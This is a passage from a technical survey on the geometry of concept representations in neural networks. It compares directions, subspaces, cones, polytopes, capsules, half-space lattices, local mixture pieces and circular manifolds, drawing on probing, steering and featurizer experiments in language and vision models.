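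Oskin traces the turn to A, the matrix for which Ah best approximates what a layer adds to an activation h. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, which stretches space along perpendicular axes, and an antisymmetric part, which causes turning. A multiple of the identity, which only scales activations, has no antisymmetric part. In these models, the antisymmetric part of A had a relative size of 0.675 to 0.687, close to the 0.706 of a random matrix. Oskin notes that the matrices that read from an activation and those that write to it have separate weights, so nothing pushes their product towards symmetry.

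A map that multiplies every length by r > 1 and also rotates still rules out bounded invariant sets other than the origin, because every other point keeps moving outwards, but it also moves most subspaces. A rotation of 29° per layer is ten times the tilt in the earlier example, and three such rotations in the same plane would leave a line nearly perpendicular to where it started. The growth and rotation in these networks therefore count against fixed bounded regions and fixed subspaces, respectively. Oskin's models have only 125 million parameters, so larger ones may rotate activations less. The closest comparison Oskin cites is by Bhattacharya and Kolli, who split the changes in six instruction-tuned models into a rotation and a remainder, and found the remainder largest at the final layer.

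### Maps between models

Maps that researchers fit between different networks come closer to a scaled rotation. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) represented each word by a vector giving the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. For each of 56 ordered pairs of language models, they fitted a rotation on the vectors of 6,000 words and used it to map the vectors of 300 other words from one model to the other.

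Adding a vector for "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy", and more than that of "carburetor". Murphy and Brostow therefore compared the transferred vector's effects on 2,499 other words with those of the receiving model's own vector. In late layers, the rank correlation was 0.72 for the rotation, 0.77 for the rotation combined with stretching based on how each model's vectors vary, and 0.78 for the best linear map. At middle depth, the figures were 0.78, 0.84 and 0.85. Nearly all of the gap between the rotation and the best linear map therefore comes from unequal stretching of the axes rather than shear.

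Across language models, vision classifiers and an image generator, the rotation achieved 81–92% of the best linear map's steering effect. But both were weak between language models and vision classifiers that had never seen text, where the rotation achieved only 20–23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector and the best linear map 23–27%.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models each trained on a single language. Affine maps had lower squared error on all 36 language pairs, but rotations were better at placing a representation nearest to its true counterpart. The paper attributes the affine maps' lower error to uneven rescaling of the axes.

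The maps can still be far from a multiple of the identity. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model. The rotations between copies were as far from the identity as randomly chosen rotations, to within 0.1%. A line that represents gender in one copy would usually point in an unrelated direction in another. Such fits also provide little evidence about growth, because a rotation cannot change lengths, and Murphy and Brostow reset the length of each vector before adding it.

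Murphy and Brostow's analysis of normalisation is more relevant to the argument from scaling. Suppose we multiply every activation h by a matrix M, and the next module receives the result divided by its length. They prove that adjusting the module's weights can undo the change only if M = cQ, where c is a number and Q is a rotation.

The map diag(2, 1) shows why unequal stretching fails. It preserves the directions of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so any correction that works for both must leave every vector unchanged. But it sends (1, 1) to (2, 1), which points in a new direction and does need correcting. Scaling every coordinate by the same number c cancels out in the normalisation. The module that reads the normalised copy therefore gets the same input whatever c is, and this would be true even if no layer ever rescaled anything.

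### The polytope lens

*Interpreting neural networks through the polytope lens* (2022) already discussed whether scale carries meaning. In the simplest networks it covers, neurons replace negative results with zero, and the boundaries where they switch on or off divide the space into polytopes. Within each polytope, the network is a single affine map. Neighbouring polytopes differ in the state of one neuron, so their maps are usually similar. Black and colleagues proposed that a feature is a group of neighbouring polytopes.

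On this view, the length of an activation can matter as much as its direction. For example, a layer might have one input x and two neurons. The first outputs x when x is positive, the second outputs x − 3 when x is above 3, and each outputs 0 otherwise. Doubling the input from 2 to 4 activates the second neuron, so the output changes from (2, 0) to (4, 1), which points in a different direction.

Black and colleagues scaled the activations in a hidden layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, without changing their direction, and the predicted class changed. For example, when they scaled up the activation from a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. They took this as evidence that directions keep their meaning only within some range of lengths. But they noted that the new class was often related to the old one, which suggests that direction still carried much of the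 meaning.

They made three predictions. The first was that directions with several unrelated meanings should pass through several regions with one meaning each. Clusters of nearby activations in InceptionV1 and GPT-2 did mostly have a single meaning, but so did many directions that they extracted from the same models. The second was that boundaries should be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The boundaries were denser there, by a small but statistically significant margin that grew in later layers.

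The third prediction was that scaling up an activation would change the predicted class where the activation crosses many polytope boundaries. This should happen if polytopes limit the range over which a direction keeps its meaning. Instead, Black and colleagues found the boundaries concentrated in a shell about halfway between the origin and the activation. Boundaries became sparser beyond the activation, yet the class still changed there. They concluded that boundaries mark at most the inner limit of that range.

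The geometry of a single layer helps explain the shell. A neuron with weights w and bias b switches where w·x + b = 0. Moving outwards through the points tx, for growing positive t, one meets this boundary at most once, at

t = −b/(w·x).

After the last such crossing, the layer applies the same affine map however large t becomes. If all the biases are zero, there are no crossings at any positive t, and each polytope consists of whole rays from the origin. Multiplying an activation by a positive number then changes neither its direction nor the polytope it lies in.

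### The exchange over layer normalisation

Nanda's comment on the post was about transformers, which, unlike InceptionV1, have layer normalisation. Every module of a transformer reads a rescaled copy of the activation. Rescaling leaves a feature intact if it is a direction, but if features are polytopes, rescaling may move the activation into a different one and change its meaning. The rescaling factor depends on the whole activation, so it would be hard for a network to keep each feature in its proper polytope. Nanda asked whether this would push networks strongly towards using directions.

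Lee Sharkey, one of Black's co-authors, thought that was reasonable. He replied that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes, for example when every boundary passes through the origin. But he added that each layer is still nonlinear after normalisation, so an explanation has to account for the nonlinearities somewhere. He said it was an open question whether the pressure towards directions is strong enough for researchers to ignore polytopes.

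Nanda answered that the view of features as directions never required the network to be linear. On that view, nonlinear functions turn meaningful directions into new meaningful directions, and researchers interpret the directions before and after each function. He also pointed out that a network with random weights divides its space into polytopes too. The existence of polytopes is therefore not evidence that they carry meaning.

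A later forum post analyses the effect in the MLP layers of GPT-2-style transformers. After layer normalisation, activations lie on a sphere. The neurons' boundaries divide the sphere into patches, and the MLP applies one affine map to each patch, though this is only approximate for GPT-2, whose neurons switch on gradually. All positive multiples of an activation normalise to the same point on the sphere, so they receive the same map. The post therefore calls each direction "monosemantic" for a given MLP, meaning only that one affine map applies to the whole direction. In the space before normalisation, each patch corresponds to a set of complete rays, even if the neurons have biases.

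One reader objected that this describes a direction by itself, while real activations are sums of many vectors. Suppose (1, 0) is the vector for red and (0, 1) is the vector for another concept. Without the other concept, every positive amount of red maps to the same point on the sphere. With one unit of the other concept, one unit of red gives an activation at 45° to the red axis, and five units give one at 11°. A neuron with its boundary at 30° therefore switches somewhere between one and five units of red. The author agreed and said the post should have made this limit clearer.

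The reader also wondered whether the effects of many other concepts might cancel out. The author suggested testing how smoothly the MLP's output changes as a normalised activation is gradually turned towards a concept's direction. If the output changes smoothly, researchers can mostly ignore the boundaries.

### Rescaling a vector and enlarging one part of it

The objection depends on the difference between rescaling a whole activation and increasing the amount of one concept in it. For example, the activation (3, 4) has 3 units of red and 4 of something else. Normalisation, simplified here to dividing by length, turns it into (0.6, 0.8).

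| Change | Activation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| Double everything | (6, 8) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| Double red only | (6, 4) | (0.83, 0.55) |
| Multiply red by 100 | (300, 4) | (1.00, 0.01) |
| Multiply the rest by 10 | (3, 40) | (0.07, 1.00) |

A network that is invariant to scale can therefore still respond to how much of a concept is present, because the next module receives the amount of red relative to everything else. The amount in the running total has no upper limit, but the normalised amount can never exceed 1. As red approaches this maximum, the other concepts almost vanish from the normalised copy. Evidence that doubling an entire activation changes nothing is therefore not evidence that a concept stays the same when only its own component doubles.

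*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) treats enlarging one coordinate like scaling the whole activation, but enlarging one coordinate changes the activation's direction. The paper correctly states that, with normalised inputs, the next block depends far more on an activation's direction than on its scale. It does not follow, as the paper infers, that one coordinate can become very large without changing much of what the block computes. Even when that coordinate already dominates, as in (100, 1), doubling it halves the other coordinate after normalisation.

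A dominant coordinate can also preserve scale information when activations are normalised. A reader of the exchange with Nanda mentioned that some GPT-2 models seem to have a direction with very large values, and suggested that it might serve this purpose. If the first coordinate is always 100, then (100, 1, 2) and (100, 2, 4) normalise to roughly (1, 0.01, 0.02) and (1, 0.02, 0.04). Both vectors are divided by nearly the same number, so the doubling of the other two coordinates survives.

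The invariance has another limit. A module gives the same output when its input activation is rescaled, but that output is added to a running total whose length has changed. If n(h) is the normalised copy of h and F is the module, the original activation becomes h + F(n(h)) and the doubled one becomes 2h + F(n(h)). The second is not twice the first, because the module's output has not doubled. If the module adds (0, 2), then (3, 4) becomes (3, 6), at 63° to the red axis, while (6, 8) becomes (6, 10), at 59°. Later modules therefore receive different directions. Doubling an activation reduces how much the network's later additions change its direction.

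### Length and direction in seven language models

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tests how much an activation's length reveals about concepts. For each model and dataset, the paper trains three linear probes: one on the raw activation h, one on the activation scaled to unit length, h/‖h‖, and one on the length ‖h‖ alone. The datasets cover truthfulness (TruthfulQA), sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB) and toxicity (CivilComments). Each cell below gives the accuracy of the three probes in that order, in percent, with chance near 50.

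| Model | TruthfulQA | SST-2 | CivilComments | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.6 / 81.1 / 53.8 | 92.5 / 92.4 / 53.4 | 84.0 / 83.9 / 53.1 | 88.5 / 88.4 / 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.1 / 70.1 / 57.9 | 91.5 / 91.4 / 51.0 | 80.6 / 80.2 / 52.9 | 87.3 / 86.9 / 53.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 57.6 / 58.4 / 51.7 | 71.6 / 71.0 / 48.8 | 65.9 / 65.0 / 46.6 | 75.4 / 74.5 / 51.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.4 / 80.6 / 51.5 | 92.8 / 93.0 / 49.7 | 84.0 / 84.0 / 56.8 | 88.9 / 88.9 / 53.9 |
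| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 73.6 / 74.0 / 56.2 | 88.9 / 88.9 / 51.0 | 78.6 / 78.4 / 48.1 | 83.6 / 83.8 / 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 66.2 / 66.5 / 56.1 | 87.5 / 87.5 / 52.9 | 76.1 / 76.5 / 54.6 | 79.5 / 79.9 / 55.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 86.0 / 85.5 / 50.5 | 92.0 / 92.5 / 45.2 | 83.9 / 84.5 / 47.1 | 91.2 / 91.0 / 52.4 |

Removing length never changed accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points. The probes given only length scored between 45.2% and 57.9%. On TruthfulQA they scored above 50% for all seven models, so length may be weakly related to truthfulness, but the differences are small.

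Comparing raw and unit-length activations is a weak test for most of these models. In the Llama and Qwen models, the standard deviation of activation length at the last token of a prompt, three-quarters of the way through the network, was only 6–9% of the average, so dividing by length hardly changes the data. Gemma is a better test because its figure was 53%, and its raw and unit-length probes also agreed to within a point. But Gemma's probes were the least accurate, and they barely beat chance on TruthfulQA. Also, a linear probe on length can only detect that one class's activations tend to be longer than the other's, so it would miss a concept whose examples have middling lengths.

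Aparin and Gaintseva then changed length and direction separately while the models ran. They set the cosine between each activation and the concept's direction to γ and multiplied the activation's original length by β. A higher γ means stronger steering. They measured the damage with perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The table gives perplexity relative to the unsteered model, averaged over models and datasets. The last column gives the percentage-point change in the targeted behaviour across the four values of β.

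| γ | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | +0.8 to +2.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | +6.0 to +6.5 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | +6.7 to +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | +2.3 to +4.8 |

Length had little effect on the targeted behaviour but greatly affected perplexity under strong steering. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that direction controls the concept and length controls stability. However, the largest differences come from models that steering had already broken, since even the best setting at γ = 0.7 raised perplexity more than eightyfold. At γ = 0.3, where the models still worked and the behaviour changed almost as much as at any other strength, a 20% increase in length had little effect.

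They suggest that a longer activation can hold more information besides the steered concept. Their comparison with ordinary steering, which adds a multiple of the concept's direction, fits this. If an activation starts perpendicular to the concept and keeps its length, steering it to γ = 0.7 shrinks everything else in it to 71% of its original size. Adding the concept until the activation points in the same direction leaves the rest unchanged and makes the activation 1.4 times as long. Under strong steering, the additive method usually harmed perplexity and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, much less.

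But the next module reads a normalised copy, in which the two activations look the same, so room within a single activation cannot be the whole explanation. Another possible explanation is that later modules compute their outputs from a distorted direction, and adding those outputs to the running total changes a longer activation less. Aparin and Gaintseva did not test this.

Their experiments cover one layer per model and one way of finding a concept's direction, and the values of β they tried change an activation's length by at most 20%, far less than length grows across a whole network. Within those limits, the probes support the premise that length carries little information about these concepts, but not the conclusion that the concepts are subspaces. A probe on unit-length activations separates positive from negative sentiment with a boundary on a sphere. The activations on the positive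 side can have any length, but they cover a limited range of angles, and reversing the direction of one may well turn positive sentiment into negative.

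## Cones, half-spaces, local regions and curved manifolds

Several proposals represent a concept as a set of activations that is limited in direction but unlimited in length, which makes it neither a bounded region nor a subspace. Others use small bounded pieces, or curves and surfaces that lie inside a subspace.

### Cones and patches on the sphere

Take a set P of points on the unit sphere, which consists of all points at distance 1 from the origin, and draw the ray from the origin through each of them. Together the rays form the set

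C = {tu : u in P, t > 0}.

Multiplying a point of C by a positive number moves it along its ray, so it stays in C. Dividing every nonzero point of C by its length gives back P. A cone and its patch on the sphere therefore determine each other, except for whether the cone includes the origin. For example, the unbounded wedge around the disc at (3, 0) corresponds to the arc of the unit circle within 19.5° of (1, 0), which is about 0.68 long.

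Convexity needs some care on the sphere because the straight segment between two points leaves the surface. For example, the midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which lies inside the unit circle. Dividing it by its length moves it to (0.71, 0.71), halfway along the arc between the two points. In general, dividing each point on a segment by its length turns the segment into the shorter arc between the endpoints' directions, unless those directions are opposite. A cone whose patch has no opposite points is therefore convex exactly when the patch contains the shorter arc between any two of its points. Gärdenfors's polar convexity also defines betweenness partly through angles.

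Every patch on the sphere is bounded because the sphere is bounded, so a useful definition of a concept bounded in angle should require all its directions to lie within some angle of less than 90° from a central axis. No linear subspace meets this condition except the origin itself. A line through the origin meets the sphere at two opposite points, and a plane through the origin meets it in a full circle.

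Rescaling an activation by a positive factor keeps it inside a cone, but adding other concepts can move it out of a narrow one. If another concept adds (0, 2) to the red activation (3, 0), the result is (3, 2), which is 34° from the red axis and outside the wedge. It is still in the half-space of points with a positive first coordinate. If activations are sums of many concepts, the cone for red has to be wide in the directions of the other concepts.

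### Capsules

A capsule is a cone cut off at an inner and an outer distance from the origin. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, use this shape to measure a concept's spread in angle and in length separately. They measure angle by the cosine distance between an activation x and a unit vector a,

d(x, a) = 1 − (x·a)/‖x‖,

which is 0 if the two point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. The capsule consists of all x with

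d(x, a) ≤ s and n_low ≤ ‖x‖ ≤ n_high.

To find the axis a, they scale each example to length 1, average the results and scale the average to length 1. The angular span s is the largest cosine distance between an example and the axis. The norm band runs from the length of the shortest example to that of the longest.

The examples (3, 1), (3, −1) and (5, 0) give a capsule with axis (1, 0), a span of 0.05 (18°) and a norm band from 3.16 to 5. Doubling (3, 1) keeps its direction but raises its norm to 6.32, which is outside the capsule. The midpoint of (3, 1) and (3, −1) is (3, 0), whose norm of 3 is below the band, so this capsule is not convex either.

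Tang and colleagues fitted about 260,000 capsules to visual and verbal concepts at many layers of several models, using 50 examples for each fit. On average, 94.3% of new examples fell inside. This is weak evidence about the shape of concepts, because almost any cloud of points would give the same figure. A new example has a 1 in 51 chance of exceeding the largest of 50 earlier values drawn in the same way. A capsule has three such limits (the widest angle, the shortest length and the longest length), so about 3 in 51 new examples should fall outside it, leaving 94.1% inside. For visual concepts, the same calculation gives 88.5% for fits with 25 examples, where the measured figure was 87.8%, and 97.0% for fits with 100, where it was 97.1%.

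A better test is whether the capsule excludes examples of other concepts. Tang and colleagues measure this with a score that is 0.5 if examples and non-examples are equally likely to fall inside the capsule, and 1 if only examples do. Visual concepts scored between 0.50 and 0.55, so their capsules barely separated examples from non-examples. Concepts defined by particular words scored 0.79 in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B.

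They also compared the capsule with a cone, a ball and a norm band alone. The table gives the share of new examples inside each shape, then the separation score, for limits that include all the fitted examples and for two tighter settings.

| Shape | All examples | 90% limits | 80% limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule | 94.3% / 0.583 | 76.9% / 0.641 | 60.9% / 0.673 |
| Cone | 97.5% / 0.578 | 86.2% / 0.635 | 75.0% / 0.665 |
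| Ball | 97.7% / 0.568 | 86.5% / 0.620 | 75.7% / 0.649 |
| Norm band | 96.2% / 0.514 | 86.7% / 0.526 | 76.9% / 0.532 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that direction accounts for most of the separation and that length adds a little. But length adds nothing when the shapes cover similar shares of the examples. The capsule that covers 76.9% scores 0.641, while the cone that covers 75.0% scores 0.665. This agrees with Aparin and Gaintseva's finding that length carries almost no information about the concepts they tested. However, the cone's lead over the ball is also small, and neither shape was tested on activations longer than the model ordinarily produces.

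The span has weaknesses as a measure of a concept's width. It depends heavily on outliers, and tightening the limits to 95% shrank it to 71–83% of its original value. It can also hide gaps. For "stripes" in one layer of CLIP, a single span of 70° covered two separate clusters of examples' directions. Tang and colleagues chose capsules because their parameters are easy to interpret and compare, and they don't claim that concepts have this shape.

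### Concepts as intersections of half-spaces

A cone can also have flat sides, each set by one attribute. In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (ICLR 2026), Bo Xiong gives each attribute m a direction d_m and a threshold τ_m. An object with vector v has the attribute if v·d_m ≥ τ_m. A concept is a set of attributes, and its region contains the points that meet the threshold for every attribute in the set.

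Suppose three coordinates measure how animate, how furry and how prone to barking something is. "Animal" requires a first coordinate of at least 2, and "dog" also requires second and third coordinates of at least 1. The point (5, 3, 4) is then a dog and therefore an animal, while (5, −2, 0), perhaps a trout, is an animal but not a dog. Adding an attribute to a concept can only remove points from its region, so the region for "dog" lies within the region for "animal".

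Subtracting c = (2, 1, 1) from every vector turns all three thresholds into zero. Such a shift exists whenever the attribute directions are linearly independent. The region for a set Y of attributes then becomes

R(Y) = {v : v·d_m ≥ 0 for every m in Y},

which is a convex cone with flat sides. Rescaling the shifted vectors leaves every concept in place. Rescaling the original vectors may not. Halving the dog at (3, 1.5, 1.5) gives (1.5, 0.75, 0.75), which is neither a dog nor an animal.

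These cones are usually very wide. As in Rajendran and colleagues' account, a few readings leave most dimensions free, so the region contains whole lines and is unbounded in both length and angle. This also makes the region robust, because adding another concept in those free dimensions cannot move a dog's activation out of the dog region.

Regions of this kind can be combined by simple logical operations. The intersection of two concepts' regions, which Xiong calls their meet, requires the attributes of both. Their join is the most specific concept that includes both. Xiong defines it as the union of the two regions, but a union of convex regions need not be convex. For example, the union of the half-planes x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 contains (0, −3) and (−3, 0) but not their midpoint, (−1.5, −1.5). In an exact hierarchy, the join would require only the attributes that the two concepts share.

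Because real examples overlap, the experiments replace strict inclusion with a score. Each concept A has a profile π_A, which lists its average readings on all the attributes and is scaled to length 1. The score for "A is a kind of B" is

Σ φ(π_B(m)) · σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m)),

where both sums run over all attributes m, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and φ(x) = log(1 + e^x). In words, the score averages how strongly A has each attribute, giving more weight to the attributes that matter for B. With two attributes, let the profile of "animal" be (1, 0) and that of "dog" (0.6, 0.8). The score for "a dog is a kind of animal" is then 0.66, and the reverse scores 0.61. The order is right but the margin is thin. No score can exceed 0.73, because no entry of a profile can exceed 1.

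Xiong tested the half-space model on five branches of WordNet, a database of word meanings arranged in a hierarchy. GPT-4o, a language model, supplied the attributes and decided which objects had them. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, a direction and a threshold recovered these judgements for animals with an F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, of 82.5%, compared with 45.3% for random directions. When the task was to identify which concepts are kinds of others, the F1 on animals was 77.1%, compared with 66.7% for a method based on class averages and 47.3% for chance. The half-space method scored higher in nearly every comparison, but for Mistral-7B on plants it scored 57.1% and the class-average method scored 60.5%.

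These results support the idea that a few weighted sums can recover much of a hierarchy. They are weaker evidence for cones, since a threshold can also separate two bounded regions. Some examples also fit the logic poorly. The best-ranked terms for the meet of "horse" and "zebra" were "horse", "pony" and "stallion", none of which is a kind of zebra.

### Many small regions

A concept might also be spread over many small pieces, each nearly flat. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe activations with a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model in which each activation x comes from one of K pieces:

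x = μ_k + W_k z + ε.

μ_k is the centre of piece k, the columns of W_k are the main directions in which activations vary around that centre, z holds ten coordinates drawn from a bell curve, and ε is noise. The centre and the ten directions define an affine subspace. Because the coordinates follow a bell curve, most activations lie close to a bounded part of that subspace around the centre.

Whether a piece has an outer limit depends on how one assigns points to it. The model gives piece k a share of responsibility for x equal to

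R_k(x) = π_k p_k(x) / Σ_j π_j p_j(x),

where p_k is the density of piece k and π_k is its overall frequency. Suppose that two equally common pieces on a line have their centres at 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. The point 1 belongs to the piece at 0 with a responsibility of 98%. The point 100 belongs almost entirely to the piece at 4, although neither piece would ever plausibly produce it. As with nearest prototypes, the most responsible piece can claim an unbounded region even though its typical examples lie close together. Doubling an activation can therefore move it far from its piece, into another piece or into a part of the space where no activations normally occur.

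Shafran and colleagues fitted 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 pieces to 100 million activations at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some pieces were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts. Others covered a broad theme such as films, and directions within the piece separated fantasy from detective stories. Some themes, such as emotions, spanned several neighbouring pieces, including ones for happiness and surprise. Of 670 pieces, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, but only 20% shared it with all three. Because researchers choose the number of pieces, the boundaries of a piece may not match those of a concept.

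Shafran and colleagues tested which parts of the description matter for the model's answers by changing selected parts of its activations and checking whether the answers changed as intended. The RAVEL benchmark concerns facts such as the continent a place is in, and the MCQA benchmark concerns which answer position a model picks in a multiple-choice question. The table gives accuracy in percent for Gemma-2-2B. DAS is a supervised method that learns which subspace to change.

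| Task | Sparse autoencoder | Local pieces | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Multiple-choice position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |

Using only the centres barely changed the results for continent, language and country, but it cut accuracy on multiple-choice position from 80% to 39%. This model therefore relies mostly on which region an activation is in for facts like the continent, but on where the activation lies along directions within that region for the answer position.

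The pieces also scored higher for interpretability, though the two methods were tested differently. Weighted by size, 96% of an activation's description in terms of pieces had a clear meaning, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders. People judged whether an activation's position within a piece placed it among similar examples, while a language model judged whether existing descriptions of the autoencoder's vectors matched the context. Moving activations towards a centre steered the models better than sparse autoencoders did in most settings, but prompting worked better still.

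### A circle inside a plane

Days of the week show why "is it a subspace?" may have two correct answers. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that some language models arrange the days in order around a circle. A linear map into two dimensions sends day number α approximately to

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)),

so neighbouring days are about 51° apart. The months form a similar circle of twelve.

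The circle lies in a plane, and a plane through the origin is a linear subspace. The circle itself is not a subspace, because it doesn't contain the sum of two days or the double of any day. It is also not convex, because the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre. Engels and colleagues say that such features are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, but not in the sense of being one-dimensional.

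They also define a feature as genuinely multidimensional if no rotation and shift lets you split it into two statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might fail this test, since knowing one may tell you little about the other. A circle passes it, because knowing the horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible vertical ones.

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle to calculate. Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and Llama answered 29. On 144 similar questions about months, they got 125 and 143 right. Engels and colleagues then moved the representation of the starting day to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation with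 one from a question about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 day questions correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

They also placed points at other distances from the centre, from zero to twice the circle's radius. The results suggested that the angle determines the day. If so, each day occupies a wedge of about 51° in the plane, and each wedge is a convex cone. The space for days of the week is a plane, examples of Monday cluster near one point in it, and the region the model treats as Monday may be an unbounded wedge. But the experiment tested no points beyond twice the radius, so it does not show how far the wedge extends.

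Points along the arc between two days are also meaningful. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday along the circle, and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday. The straight line from Monday to Thursday, however, passes close to the centre, where the angle gives little information about the day.

Curved arrangements occur elsewhere too. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a survey by the interpretability company Goodfire, lists studies that found smooth curves for years in language models and surfaces for colour, ordered by hue, saturation and lightness, in image models. Goodfire's small model of a car in a valley represented the car's positions along a curve, and the straight path between two positions passed through points where the model produced garbled images. A concept with a single degree of freedom may therefore need several dimensions, and points on a straight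 line between two of its values may not represent valid values. How common this is in language models remains unclear. Engels and colleagues say they do not know why they found so few interpretable multidimensional features.

### Blocks of directions

A sparse autoencoder assigns a direction to each feature, so it tends to split a circle into many separate features. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, use blocks of directions in their place. Their model resembles the Minkowski hypothesis, which Fel also helped to propose, but it replaces convex polytopes with manifolds, which are smooth shapes such as curves and surfaces. An activation is a sum

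x = Σ m_g,

taken over the few concepts g that are present, where m_g is a point on the manifold of concept g. Each manifold lies in its own subspace of a few dimensions.

Goodfire's block-sparse featurizer learns these subspaces from activations. It writes m_g = z_g D_g, where the rows of D_g are the directions of block g and z_g is a vector of a few coordinates. It keeps only the blocks whose z_g has the largest norm. The norm of z_g indicates how strongly the concept is present, and the direction of z_g indicates which variety of the concept it is. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) gives the example of a colour circle that activates as one unit.

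Because coordinates can be negative, each block covers a full subspace. It would cover only a cone if the featurizer replaced negative coordinates with zero, as many sparse autoencoders do. In a version without thresholds or constant terms, doubling an activation doubles the coordinates of the selected blocks and doesn't change which blocks are selected, so the strength of a concept changes but its variety does not.

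Fel and colleagues derive their objective by assuming that concepts are bounded, with the coordinates of each active block spread evenly through a ball of radius R. In the resulting objective, however, R affects only the penalty for using another block. Coordinates can exceed R, so each fitted block is an unbounded subspace.

They first tested the method on artificial data made by adding points from known circles, spheres and other shapes. The blocks recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for a sparse autoencoder. The mixture model that Shafran and colleagues use recovered only 38%. It assigns each activation to one piece, so an activation that contains two concepts needs a piece for that combination. Adding the contributions of several pieces raised the figure to 88%. Because the data were constructed as sums, the comparison favours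 methods that assume sums, and it doesn't show whether real activations are sums too.

On DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, blocks described activations in fewer bits than single directions did. The typical block used about three dimensions, even when sixteen were available. In the image classifier InceptionV1, one block captured the orientation of curves, which earlier work had split among many neurons. As a curve turns through 360°, its representation traces a closed loop. Three circular components, with one, two and three cycles per turn, account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the loop's variation. Each component occupies a plane, so representing 89% of the variation takes six dimensions, even though orientation is a single variable.

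Dividing a featurizer into blocks does not guarantee that each block holds one concept. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) cites a finding by Jerpelea and Ananthram that two blocks can hold complementary parts of one concept, even when the concept is artificial. Researchers therefore still have to check that a block contains the whole concept and nothing else before treating it as that concept's subspace.

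### A subspace for the variable, a region for the value

Many of these findings fit a simple model in which a variable such as colour corresponds to a subspace V, and a value such as red corresponds to a region K inside V. We can write each activation as v + u, where v lies in V and u is the rest of the activation. The activation represents red if v is in K, regardless of u.

In three dimensions, let V be the plane of the first two coordinates and K the disc centred at (3, 0). The red activations form an unbounded cylinder, because the third coordinate can take any value. Someone who studies only colour, in V, will see just the bounded disc K.

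In a slightly different version of this idea, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) treats the cloud of activations inside a block as the concept, with reference to Gärdenfors. For example, one block in an image generator held a region of possible pretzels, and moving through that region changed how the generated pretzel was twisted or braided.

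The pretzel example shows that "variable" and "value" are relative terms. "Pretzel" is a value of the variable "kind of food", so if variables are subspaces and values are regions, it would be a region. But the featurizer gives it its own subspace, in which twisted and braided pretzels are the regions. Similarly, "animal" is a value when compared with "plant" and a variable when its values are "dog" and "trout". A bounded disc in a plane cannot also be a subspace, so anyone reconciling the two views has to specify, for each network, which level of the hierarchy the subspaces occur at.

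The subspace half of the claim is informative only if V has few dimensions and changes to other variables do not change v. The blocks in DINOv3 have few dimensions, which supports the first condition for that model. The fragmented directions reported by Sonthalia and colleagues are evidence against a single small V that works for every kind of image. The rotations reported by Oskin are evidence against a V that stays fixed across layers.

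The main dispute now is about the shape of the region inside V. If red is the disc at (3, 0), moving v to (30, 0) should make the activation no longer red. If red is the wedge around that disc, (30, 0) is still red, perhaps intensely red. If red follows a curve, some points between two ordinary reds may not be red.

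## What measured convexity and polytopes show

Two sets of measurements that seem to support bounded concepts need a closer look. Tětková and colleagues found that many kinds of networks sort their inputs into roughly convex regions, but a convex region need not be bounded. Park and colleagues found that categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a polytope in a language model, though any handful of points are the corners of some polytope.

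### How to measure convexity from examples

*On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, a 2023 preprint published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, introduces two scores. Both use the network's predicted class for each example, which may differ from the true class. Pretrained networks had not yet learned the classes, so Tětková and colleagues froze the weights and trained a linear classifier on the last layer.

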